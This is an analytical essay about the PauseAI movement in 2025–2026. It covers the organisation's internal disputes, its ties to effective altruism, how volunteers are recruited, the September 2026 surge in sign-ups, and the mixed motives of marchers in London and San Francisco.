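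PauseAI took the opposite view. It had already argued for a different tone in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, and around September 2026 it announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US because attacking people's character was incompatible with nonviolence. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed it approved of Elmore's approach, and that they had spoken to "quite a few" others who felt the same. Another said they had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what the American group did.

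Elmore argues that publicly criticising individuals brings in volunteers and donations, according to a commenter who summarised her case. A reader of her farewell post claimed more specifically that an angry tone attracts people who still care about EA's causes but are tired of its professional culture. Both claims may be true. The attacks offend people with friends at the labs and appeal to people who feel those friendships are part of the problem. LessWrong is a poor place to judge whether the attacks attract more people than they put off, because its readers are unusually likely to know someone she has attacked, and a volunteer who joined because of one of her posts on X might never visit the site.

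### Tech workers

PauseAI's technical organisers bring work habits that sometimes fit awkwardly with advocacy. In a comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the Australian volunteer who works in IT automation complained that advocacy has vaguer metrics than their day job. The chapter is still working out how to measure what its actions achieve.

Organisers have also tried to recruit tech workers as a group. They billed a march in San Francisco on 14 November 2026 as a tech workers' march, though that is not evidence of who came. Employees of AI labs have strong reasons to stay away from such events. They could lose friends or their jobs by protesting publicly, and Elmore suspects that some who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI partly hope their company wins. Former employees are freer to speak. Kokotajlo, for example, supported Elmore in a forum thread, though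 that is a much smaller commitment than volunteering for PauseAI US.

Signing a letter is much easier than volunteering, and the experts who signed the open letter of March 2023 are a useful contrast with the volunteers. The letter asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. For *Why They're Worried*, a university course paper, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the earliest signatories that spring why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms. The interviewees included retired academics, active researchers, law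 professors and chief executives.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They shared a belief that AI was moving too fast and that someone should say so publicly. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, job losses and careless engineering than about extinction.

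About a quarter of those contacted responded, and people from MIT were overrepresented by design. People with complicated reasons for signing may also have been more eager to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with the letter. The results therefore can't be generalized to all 50,000 signatories, but they show that a prominent person may sign a call for a pause without expecting one or sharing the fear behind it. PauseAI's core volunteers, by contrast, want an actual halt, and most of their leaders fear extinction. They also spend their evenings working for the cause, which takes far more time than signing a letter.

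By 2026, people inside the labs were asking for something closer to what the activists want. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Campaigners for the October walkout also reprinted an estimate of extinction risk by Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee. Some people inside the companies are therefore worried, but we can't tell from the signatures what share of staff they represent. Signatories may also want the means to slow down without wanting to stop now. Because senior executives signed too, signing was probably safer for an engineer's career than protesting outside the office.

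### Is the movement a front for EA?

PauseAI has organisers from effective altruism (EA), recruits through EA groups and asks for money on EA's forum. Critics sometimes call the pause movement a front for EA, but a front is a group that hides who controls it. PauseAI's ties to EA are open and do not amount to control.

Funding is the strongest evidence against the charge that the movement is a front for EA. Elmore says that Open Philanthropy, by far the richest funder close to EA, turned down the idea of a pause in 2023. She believes it wanted to protect Anthropic but offers no proof. Whatever the reason, anyone who claims that EA secretly controls the movement has to explain this lack of support. Elmore does name the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, among her backers. But according to a commenter under the LessWrong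 post on the split, the Survival and Flourishing Fund later blocked funding for PauseAI because it had stopped funding advocacy altogether. PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 in three years, far less than EA's wealthy donors could have given it.

Funders can still influence a group they don't control, especially if it has little money. The same commenter suspected that PauseAI cut ties with PauseAI US partly for fear of upsetting big funders and their allies. This is a guess, and PauseAI gave other reasons, but it is more plausible than secret control by funders. An organisation that depends on a few AI safety donors will also find it hard to disprove.

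The charge fits the rest of the movement even less well. StopAI is openly hostile to EA, and its activists reportedly interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism to call him a murderer. In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* could still reasonably argue that a technical community focused on extinction had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition. Since then, Irreplaceable has brought in other kinds of groups, such as National Nurses United and Women's March, which it would be strange to describe as fronts for EA. PauseAI is better described as an offshoot of the AI safety community, a description da Rui and Fournes would probably accept, since they call its work one part of a larger AI safety ecosystem.

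## How a worried person becomes an activist

Most people who become active in PauseAI hear about the danger months or years before they act. They become convinced, look for something useful to do, sign up online, talk to a volunteer on a welcome call, and then write to a politician or go to a protest. Some take on a regular role, and a few start a local group or a national chapter. The order varies, and nobody has published figures on how many people drop out at each step. The evidence comes mainly from about half a dozen volunteers who described their own experience, all of whom completed most of these steps.

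### From first exposure to looking for something to do

Will Petillo leads the team that welcomes PauseAI's new members. In May 2025 he told the podcast Into AI Safety that he had first read about AI risk on LessWrong 10 or 15 years earlier. It seemed like an interesting problem that people might have to deal with one day, but he wasn't sure the risk was real. Then ChatGPT came out, and the problem suddenly seemed much closer. By then he had been a teacher, a paralegal, a semiconductor engineer and a video game programmer, and he was tired of making games.

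Other volunteers moved faster. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, alarmed Joseph Miller, and by 2023 he was protesting. The software developer who later quit his job began to take AGI seriously in 2025 and joined PauseAI in early 2026. The maths teacher in Australia read about the risk online, talked it over with a few people, and started contacting politicians in early 2025.

The developer was already convinced of the danger, but it took a YouTube talk by the campaigner Connor Leahy to persuade him to "finally get off my ass". The talk also gave him hope. Da Rui and Fournes think a lack of hope keeps many people from getting involved, because someone who believes that nobody can stop AI has no reason to join a group that is trying to.

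Some activists look for technical work first. Petillo used his experience with games to start building a tool for testing the safety of algorithms in simple simulated worlds. He presented it at an online gathering of AI safety volunteers and later interviewed several of them for a video series. Their ideas impressed him more than the big companies' plans did, but he realised that a good idea would achieve little if all the money went to a worse one, and concluded that policy mattered more than technical research. He could also no longer concentrate on code, and he found working with people more satisfying. He says the change involved no great inner conflict because his intellectual and personal reasons both favoured it.

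PauseAI also has room for people who could not get a job in AI safety research. The developer calls himself "a normal guy" who could never have worked in the field but can organise events and run social media accounts. Petillo meets newcomers, such as a school teacher, who hesitate to speak because they are not experts in machine learning. He tells them that people in a democracy should have an opinion on anything that affects them. His interviewer, Jacob Haimes, thought the newcomers had reason to hesitate, because many people in AI safety dismiss anyone who hasn't read the right things. If Haimes is right, some of PauseAI's volunteers may have joined because the research community turned them away.

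### Sign-up, welcome call and first action

Petillo joined PauseAI to argue with it. He had seen a link on Twitter about a protest in California, which he couldn't attend, and he worried that protests would backfire. His mother had been an environmental activist, and as a teenager he had rebelled a little by keeping his distance from activism. When he talked to the organisers on Discord, he found that they had thought about the problem more than he had assumed. Anyone who clicked the link could read the channels and drop into a weekly meeting where volunteers described their work and asked for help, so he could go from critic to member without making a formal decision.

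The process is more organised now. On its recruitment page, PauseAI invites new sign-ups to a welcome call or a local social event. Volunteers host the calls every fortnight and may also talk to newcomers individually. PauseAI sorts tasks by how long they take. Someone with five minutes can share posts, someone with an hour can hand out flyers or write a letter, and someone with five hours can go to a protest or meet a politician. Regular roles, such as editing videos or writing the newsletter, take two to five hours a week for about three months. Software volunteers can learn the skills as they go.

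By mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes. Newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, although some chapters still had room.

PauseAI tries to make the first action easy. Petillo advises beginners to send their representative a paragraph or two in their own words, because the letter only has to show that a voter cares. Few people write to politicians about AI, and one state legislator told him that even a handful of letters would make them more interested in the subject.

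The IT worker in Australia who spent six hours on a first email apparently had no such advice. The email led to a meeting, but the politician's staffer began by saying that AI policy was not their MP's department and that the MP could do nothing about it. The staffer also claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, knowing from polls that most people were worried about AI, and left "confused and demoralised". The volunteer now recognises that the staffer may well have been telling the truth, because worried people seldom write to anyone. The chapter has since started sharing sample emails and comparing the replies. An experienced volunteer can also attend a first meeting or talk it over afterwards.

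That volunteer later helped found PauseAI Australia. Another person might have given up after the same meeting, and we would never have read their account.

Some recruitment happens offline. In Portland, Oregon, Petillo handed out flyers for a meeting at a library, where he gave a short talk and then let everyone share their views. He also ran a stall at a college internship fair, where several students signed up. He planned to teach them the basics of activism, ideally ending with a presentation to their state representatives.

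Meeting other members in person can quickly deepen someone's involvement. Soon after joining online, the developer went to PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where for the first time he met people in real life who shared his worry. By March he was volunteering full time.

### Three founders

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI because he saw nobody else doing the job. According to Petillo, the open letter of March 2023 had called for a pause, but there was no lasting campaign to bring it about. Meindertsma put his job on hold and recruited the first members online. Only a handful of people came to the first protest that May. When Petillo arrived about six months after the founding, Meindertsma was still doing much of the work, while most of the others chatted, offered moral support and helped now and then. He now sits on PauseAI's board.

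Maxime Fournes took longer to decide how to act. In 2023, after years of working in deep learning, he became convinced that the race to build superintelligence was the most urgent danger. He spent around six months working out where he could have the most impact, then chose PauseAI. He worked there unpaid for two years, mostly building PauseAI France and taking part in public debate, including on French YouTube. By mid-2026 the French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff.

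Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller were the only two people at PauseAI UK's first demonstration, held outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), an article in a local London newspaper, quotes Miller's account: "The first ever protest was organised by Alistair. I showed up." Miller took about two more years to make PauseAI UK his main occupation, and even then he ran the chapter largely by himself.

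Meindertsma and Fournes were convinced of the danger before they had a group to join, and Miller's group was just him and one other person. Most people in that position would have waited for someone else to start. Luck also mattered, since small events could end an early group, and we know of these three founders partly because their groups survived.

People who start groups now get far more help. In Germany, a volunteer from the national chapter helps a new group hold its first event, and the group then joins a monthly call with the others. The chapter suggests topics for meetings and tries to keep the group going if its leader leaves. Da Rui and Fournes call the general approach "recursive organising", in which organisers spend much of their time training other people to organise. This approach makes founding a group realistic for someone who would never have started PauseAI.

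### Joining through friends and joining as a stranger

Sociologists have found that people mostly join movements through someone they already know. Da Rui and Fournes cite a 1980 study by David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson, which found that people are far more likely to join when someone they trust already has than when a stranger approaches them. Existing friendships can therefore help explain why only some people who agree with a movement join it.

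McAdam's comparison of the Freedom Summer volunteers with the applicants who withdrew also suggested that having friends involved mattered more than strength of conviction. But he was studying what he called high-risk activism. White supremacists murdered three civil rights workers in Mississippi in June 1964, and volunteers probably wanted friends alongside them because of dangers that people don't face when they join a Discord server.

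Friends can also hold people back. People have many ties, and some discourage joining, such as colleagues who find the subject embarrassing, so the outcome depends on the balance. Da Rui and Fournes draw on a later paper by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen (1993), which found that a friendship tends to bring someone into a movement when joining also fits how they already see themselves, for example as a worried parent.

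Some accounts of joining PauseAI don't seem to fit the research on recruitment through friends. Petillo followed a link on Twitter and the developer found a video, and neither mentions a friend who was already a member. Fournes describes choosing PauseAI by comparing options. These accounts may be unrepresentative, because people who spend a lot of time online are more likely to both join and write about it there, while someone who came along with a flatmate has less of a story to tell. By contrast, almost everyone at the Stop the AI Race march seems to have come through friends.

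The sociologist Damon Centola's work on how behaviour spreads helps to reconcile the two. As da Rui and Fournes explain, easy actions can spread through broadcasts and casual acquaintances, but people usually take a demanding or controversial public stand only after repeated contact with several people they trust. Centola calls this complex contagion. The developer's story fits this pattern. A stranger's video was enough to make him join a chat server, but he quit his job only after meeting other volunteers in Brussels. Petillo had also got to know people at PauseAI before he gave it most of his time. Both men made their friends in the movement after signing up but before committing themselves, so friendship may matter as much in PauseAI as in older movements, but at a later step.

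PauseAI could test this by copying McAdam's method, since some of the people who apply to volunteer presumably never do anything more. It could ask on the application form whether they know a member, then check whether those who do are more likely to attend a welcome call and to be active three months later.

Recruiting through friends also has a limit, which Petillo explains with an idea from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. A group grows fastest when its members are alike, because they find it easy to talk to each other. Eventually everyone of that type has either joined or decided not to. The group then needs different people, but these newcomers are an obvious minority and tend to get pushed out. Petillo proposes letting them form subgroups with their own ways of talking.

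### The surge of September 2026

Sign-ups in Britain jumped in September 2026. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had joined PauseAI UK's campaign "in recent days". For comparison, at 200 volunteer applications a month, the whole federation would have needed more than eight years to receive 20,000.

The main trigger was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced on X. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, dates the post to 9 September and says that Coxon feared AI could cause human extinction. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay, dates it to 8 September and adds that he thought neither company was acting responsibly.

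Other insiders soon backed the warning. The BBC, CBS and the Guardian all covered Evan Hubinger's estimate that extinction was more than 10% likely. On 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". The heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. On 14 September, Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group that distrusts those companies, published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), which urged people to believe the companies about the danger.

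Foot also credits news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Miller thought that Coxon had made the difference: "Suddenly the message clicks." So much happened within about a week that nobody can say how many people joined because of any one event.

PauseAI's existing volunteers were ready to respond. The emergency protest that Laiba Rehman helped to organise was a response to Coxon's resignation, Huck reported. Campaigners were outside Downing Street about a week after the resignation, on Tuesday 15 September according to Foot, or Wednesday 16 September according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). A few months earlier, da Rui and Fournes had argued that a movement must prepare for this kind of moment, which they called a "moment of the whirlwind". The phrase comes from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who use it for a sudden rush of participation far beyond a movement's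 usual following.

We know very little about the people who signed up. Foot gives no source for the claim that there were tens of thousands of them and does not explain what signing up involved. It could have meant joining a mailing list, signing a petition or applying to volunteer. The article also does not describe the newcomers' ages, jobs or politics. Miller said that huge numbers were joining for the first time, which makes it unlikely that most were returning supporters, but Miller may have been overly enthusiastic as a director speaking during a surge.

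Most of the newcomers probably did no more than sign up, at least at first. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that a PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people. If at least 20,000 people had signed up in September, no more than one in twenty of them can have attended, and the true share must have been lower because longer-standing members surely went too. Some who stayed at home may still have written to a politician. Others may have wanted to help but found nobody free to talk to them, since PauseAI was already struggling to absorb new volunteers before the surge. It was also short of money, and in mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes expected their funds to run out in October.

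### Does evidence recruit people, or do other people?

PauseAI UK explains its growth with a simple model in which each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they become concerned about superhuman AI. These thresholds form a bell curve, with most people near the average. As AI improves, the evidence gets stronger and passes more people's thresholds. PauseAI UK therefore expects AI progress to be its main source of recruits, and sees its job as giving people something to do once they are worried.

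The table shows what the model implies, with the evidence in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely values spread around their average.

| Strength of the evidence | Share of people convinced | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations below the average threshold | 0.003% | — |
| 3 below | 0.13% | 43-fold |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 17-fold |
| 1 below | 16% | 7-fold |
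| Equal to the average threshold | 50% | 3-fold |

In a country with 50 million adults, the step from the second row to the third would raise the number of convinced people from about 67,000 to 1.1 million. Another equal step would add far more people, but the growth rate would fall by more than half. On a bell curve, steady gains in evidence produce growth that keeps slowing, whereas PauseAI UK expects the number of worried people to grow exponentially if AI's abilities do. Faster gains could hide the slowdown for a while, but the number of convinced people can't exceed the population.

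The model fits opinion polls badly if we use it to predict who joins. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 American adults in a YouGov survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. If they meant it, the evidence had already passed the average American's threshold, and the number of convinced people could not double. Yet almost none of them had joined anything. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, and PauseAI UK accepts that concern does not automatically lead to action. In that case, the model explains why people worry, but we still need another explanation of why some of them join.

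One way to save the model is to assume that people have a second, much higher threshold for joining. The movement would then be near the top of the table, where a modest increase in evidence multiplies its membership many times over, so a surge like September's would be unsurprising. But nobody has measured either the evidence or the thresholds, so this version could explain almost any surge after it has happened.

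September also fits poorly with the idea that AI progress draws people into the movement. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at around the same time, but people talked about a resignation and an estimate of extinction risk. An insider's warning is reasonable evidence for someone who can't judge the technology, but it was not a new kind of evidence. Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost prominent staff over safety. The warning's timeframe also changed slightly in public coverage. Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, while Foot told readers of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade".

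The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a different sort of threshold in 1978. In his model, people decide whether to act by looking at how many others are already acting. He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, a second will riot once one other person does, a third once two others do, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. The first person sets off the second, who sets off the third, until all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the first riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as a violent mob and the other as a peaceful gathering with a single troublemaker.

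The same thing happens when thresholds follow a bell curve and depend on other people. Suppose the average person will act once 25% of the population is acting. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, about 2% of people will act without waiting for anyone, a few more will follow them, and the movement will stop growing at about 4%. If the standard deviation is 13 points, the movement will keep growing until nearly everybody has joined. No pollster could detect such a small difference in advance. In PauseAI UK's model, by contrast, a small change in people's thresholds leads only to a small change in the number convinced.

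Granovetter's model fits PauseAI UK's first protest well. Stewart was willing to stand outside Google DeepMind alone, and Miller was willing to be the second person there. The model also resembles the view of da Rui and Fournes, who compare private worry about AI to a good restaurant that looks empty. People would rather eat somewhere crowded, because nobody will blame them if the food is bad. Da Rui and Fournes think that once enough serious people are openly concerned, speaking up becomes safe, and each person who does so makes it easier for the next.

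The September surge probably involved both processes. People heard new warnings and saw that respectable people were no longer embarrassed to give them. But those respectable people were mainly researchers and chief executives, not protesters, so the surge does not show that large protests attract more protesters. If most people join because of the evidence, organisers should concentrate on welcoming those who come to them after following the news, but a large, visible protest would itself help to recruit people who are waiting for others to join. PauseAI could easily test whether numbers matter by telling half the visitors to its sign-up page how many people have already joined, then comparing the sign-up rates of the two halves.

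## What moves them: extinction, duty, work and other grievances

Most of PauseAI's leaders fear that AI will kill everyone. Many of the people who join or march with them worry more about their work, the environment or the power of a few companies. The evidence on their reasons comes from a dozen or so activists who have explained themselves in public, and from organisers' guesses about everyone else.

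### Fear of extinction

Laiba Rehman, the astrophysics student who volunteers for PauseAI, originally wanted to cure death. Huck reported that after she lost her religious faith, she could not stop thinking that she and everyone she loved had only one lifetime, so she took up biology alongside her degree in the hope of extending it. Then she became convinced that AI could wipe out humanity long before she grew old, perhaps within two years. She told the magazine that she often cries over this because "I love everyone and I don't want the world to end".

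Rehman still sees AI's potential and thinks there is time to change course. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Foot that without a pause, a 10% chance of extinction is "somewhat optimistic", but that he doesn't expect to die this way because he thinks people will see the danger and stop.

Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, became afraid more slowly. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, he thought a machine smarter than people was possible but at least 50 years away. ChatGPT began to change his mind. Then he worked with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and the danger suddenly seemed near. At 30, he has given up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. He explains his worry with Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice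 brings a broom to life and can't make it stop.

Parents in the movement often talk about their children, as Will Fithian did in San Francisco. This makes sense partly because children have more years to lose. If AI killed everyone in ten years, a 50-year-old might lose 25 years of life and a ten-year-old more than 60. Parents also find it easier to care about a danger to their children than one to "humanity", because they already protect their children every day.

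People who fear disaster from AI imagine different outcomes. Protesters photographed for Huck had built a spinning "Wheel of P(doom)" with segments for "Everyone Dies", "We're OK", "AI Dictatorship" and "Humans Obsolete". A marcher at PauseAI UK's protest on 21 November 2026 told reporters that AI models were already getting out of control, which could be very dangerous in critical areas. The marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. People who make that comparison are frightened, but they also believe that governments have solved a similar problem before.

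### Moral duty

Some activists think that building these systems is simply wrong. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, wrote in a comment under the funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes that his organisation considers advancing AI capabilities "personally and morally wrong". A colleague agreed, and thought it especially wrong for employees who believe their companies have a serious chance of destroying humanity. The colleague also blamed sales staff and designers, because they could all work elsewhere.

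The argument from duty is that nobody may knowingly help impose a serious risk of death on other people, and that being one of thousands of employees doesn't excuse someone who is free to leave. Many people in AI safety reply that a careful person at a lab does more good than whoever would replace them. That holds only if the careful person changes what the lab does, which outsiders can rarely check.

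Holly Elmore blames even people who only cooperate with the labs. One of her critics complained in the same discussion that she had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. A more sympathetic reader understood her to be saying that such people are "complicit in evil". By this standard, anyone who knows about the danger can hardly stay neutral, and keeping quiet to protect a friendship or a career counts as taking part.

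Elmore also feels a duty towards AI systems. She worries that future ones may be conscious, and thinks a pause is the only safe next step for their sake too. This motive seems rare in the movement, but it can lead someone to want a pause even if they don't expect AI to harm people.

A sense of duty can keep people protesting even when the cause looks hopeless, because they can object to AI development they think is wrong whatever the odds of stopping it. People who protest only out of fear for their lives have little reason to continue at that point.

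### The London march of February 2026

The best-documented example of mixed motives is a march of around 300 people through King's Cross, London, on 28 February 2026. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, Mad Youth Organise and other grassroots groups. They demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) described as the first step towards binding international regulation.

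The marchers set off from OpenAI's offices and stopped for speeches outside Google DeepMind and other companies. Outside DeepMind, Maxime Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." He listed their concerns as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, and said they had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Transformer's reporter, who walked with them, also found that the marchers disagreed with one another.

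**Corporate power.** Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. She said her case had shown that "even tech monopolies are not above the law". Outside Meta's offices, Lydia, who led the chants, reminded the crowd of social media's failures and asked whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

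That October, protesters in San Francisco expressed the same anger with signs that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", KQED reported. People can feel this way even if they have no opinion about superintelligence or think AI is mostly hype. It is also the grievance the movement's two camps share most easily, since da Rui and Fournes complain that the labs are racing ahead "without democratic buy-in". But it can turn into hostility. One chant on the London march told chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement, and members of PauseAI UK then argued at length in their online chat about whether to use the word "techbro".

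**Work and art.** Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come together, one with a flag she had made that read "AI is the thief of everything". She told Transformer that AI "is just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us", which combines a complaint about copying with a fear of losing her income. Her friend feared a time when they "won't have to make work" and creativity itself is crushed. A law that made AI companies pay for the books they copy would address the copying and perhaps some of the lost income, but not the friend's fear about creativity.

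Such fears extend beyond artists. Huck mentions that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in 2026, and that Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts while its profits soared. PauseAI now campaigns on job losses under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". Da Rui and Fournes present jobs as an accessible way to start a conversation about extinction. In France, the campaign produced simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and more than seventy personal testimonies.

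**Trivial uses.** Several marchers thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things, such as making memes, and worried that relying on it would harm mental development. A musician called Andy proposed a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. A pause, by contrast, would stop companies from building more powerful models but would not restrict how people use existing ones.

**The environment.** Marchers often brought up data centres and the water they use. This was partly a result of the organisers' choice of allies, since the march was supported by Global Action Plan, an environmental charity coordinating several demonstrations against data centres that weekend. The same complaint appeared on signs in San Francisco in October and was prominent at another London march in December.

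**Autonomous weapons.** Irina Tavera of PauseAI spoke about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. She compared AI with the early nuclear age and argued that countries can choose to cooperate. The subject was in the news that week because Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon and OpenAI had replaced it as the supplier of AI for classified military systems. Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be discussing this, but the marchers the reporter asked had not followed the story. Military AI seems to have mattered more to the speakers than to the crowd. That may change, since Social Change Lab has found, according to Transformer, that it is the issue most likely to persuade people that AI is dangerous.

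Callum Burns-Curd, the computational intelligence graduate, doubted that existing models could cause a catastrophe but found the speed of progress alarming. Burns-Curd's main concern was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips: "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity."

### The wish to stop worrying alone

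Some people join partly because worrying alone is unpleasant. On its Australian web page, PauseAI acknowledges that thinking about catastrophes is psychologically difficult and that many people assume they can do nothing about them. It tells readers that "it's better to act than to simply worry".

The software developer who first met other worried people in Brussels called it "a wonderful time". He now finds the work "super rewarding", even though building a movement is hard when so few people take the issue seriously. Da Rui and Fournes want their local groups to be places where caring about AI risk is normal, which they expect will attract people and keep them.

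The desire for company explains why someone who is already frightened might prefer a weekly meeting to signing petitions at home. It probably isn't enough to make someone join, since lonely people can find company in other groups.

### How common each motive is

Nobody has measured how common each motive is among people who join. The only estimate comes from David Gould, a maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia's small chapter. He thinks about half of its members care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

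Elmore has described PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want a pause for any reason. Besides people who fear extinction, she has listed artists, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, members of the American actors' union who want to protect their digital likenesses, and diplomats concerned about equality between rich and poor countries. She did not say how many of each there were, and some groups may have very few members. She said extinction is the main fear of most leaders in both PauseAI organisations, which fits what those leaders say in interviews.

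One participant guessed that Pull the Plug had brought about three people to the February march for every one who came through PauseAI. That would mean about 75 of the 300 marchers came through PauseAI. If half of those 75 resembled Gould's recruits, fewer than 40 of them came mainly because they feared extinction. This estimate multiplies one guess by another, and some of Pull the Plug's supporters may have feared extinction too. Still, it helps explain why Transformer's reporter heard so much about water at a march for AI safety.

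Many people also have more than one reason, like the Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer who marched as a climate activist, a mother and a creative worker. A survey that allowed only one answer would make her motives look clearer than they are.

### Does a broad membership help?

Elmore thinks these groups can work together without conflict. She argues that if companies stop building more powerful models, that helps both the artist who fears replacement and the person who fears extinction, so neither has to decide whose problem matters more. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug similarly told Transformer that there are "good points on both sides" and that the two sides need each other to have any effect.

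Da Rui and Fournes give a more practical reason. They want to reach critical mass within two or three years, which they think requires a "broad church" across mainstream politics. They also believe that movements grow faster when members are protecting themselves than when they are acting for others, such as future generations. If so, people who see AI as a threat to their own jobs would be easier to mobilise than people who see it as a danger to humanity. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, added that a public movement about AI is coming anyway, and that a group concerned with labour or copyright will lead it if PauseAI doesn't.

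People who want a pause for different reasons may accept different substitutes for it. A government could offer artists payment for their work, require data centres to use less water and regulate layoffs. Each offer might satisfy some of the marchers, but none would reduce the risk of extinction. A coalition that looks united while it has no power could therefore break up as soon as politicians start to negotiate.

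Another commenter relayed a related worry from the movement's critics that powerful interests would take it over and use its energy to get rules that suit them. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a precise demand makes this harder, and cite Occupy Wall Street as a movement that united people in dissent without a clear demand. PauseAI also has a charter and can take its name away from a chapter that drifts.

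In its list of dangers, PauseAI treats supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms as a warning sign, and it promises to keep its distance from general anti-AI sentiment. Yet it is proud of having co-organised a march where one flag called AI the thief of everything. That distance is hard to keep at joint events, because PauseAI can control what its chapters publish but not what its partners' supporters paint on their flags.

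One marcher, who does technical AI safety research, thought the message had already suffered. In a comment under the appeal, this person supported working with other groups and didn't mind that some of the speeches were "dumb", but objected that a PauseAI representative gave a speech without mentioning extinction. The same person had noticed this omission in PauseAI's campaigns to contact British MPs. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak about existential risk at the march. Several people spoke for PauseAI, so both accounts may be right about different speeches.

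Gould agrees that PauseAI could turn into a general "anti-AI vehicle". His PauseAI chapter accepts people with other concerns but talks to politicians and journalists mainly about extinction. When someone raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction.

#### What happened at the assembly

The best test of whether a broad march changes minds is the people's assembly that ended the day, held in a church hall in Bloomsbury and run by a group called Assemble. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If they are right, a broad event can win supporters for PauseAI's particular demand.

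The technical researcher was there and remembered no convergence. People sat at tables of about eight and told each other their concerns. One person from each table then read out a list, and someone combined the lists at the end. Extinction appeared on several lists because people who already believed in it had brought it up. Before the march began, the organisers had already agreed to demand a pause. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* reports a third version, in which dozens of people developed a strategy for action and movement-building that Pull the Plug would promote in the following months.

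The researcher's account is the most convincing because it is specific and comes from someone who fears extinction, likes the coalition and was considering a donation to PauseAI. However, the researcher could hear only one table's conversation and may have missed someone elsewhere in the room changing their mind. It would be surprising if nobody did, but a list of concerns read out in a church hall is not evidence that the people who wrote it now want a pause.

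#### Separate marches in the autumn

*One year of PauseAI UK* lists the February event among the group's achievements, but the next big London marches were separate. PauseAI UK marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Mills reported that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion took the same route on 5 December, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

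The groups advertised quite different causes. Pull The Plug's sign-up page for December, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, privacy, environmental damage, and the harm AI does to women, racialised people and trans people. The organisers called for democratic oversight and regulation but did not mention extinction or a pause. People signing up could choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

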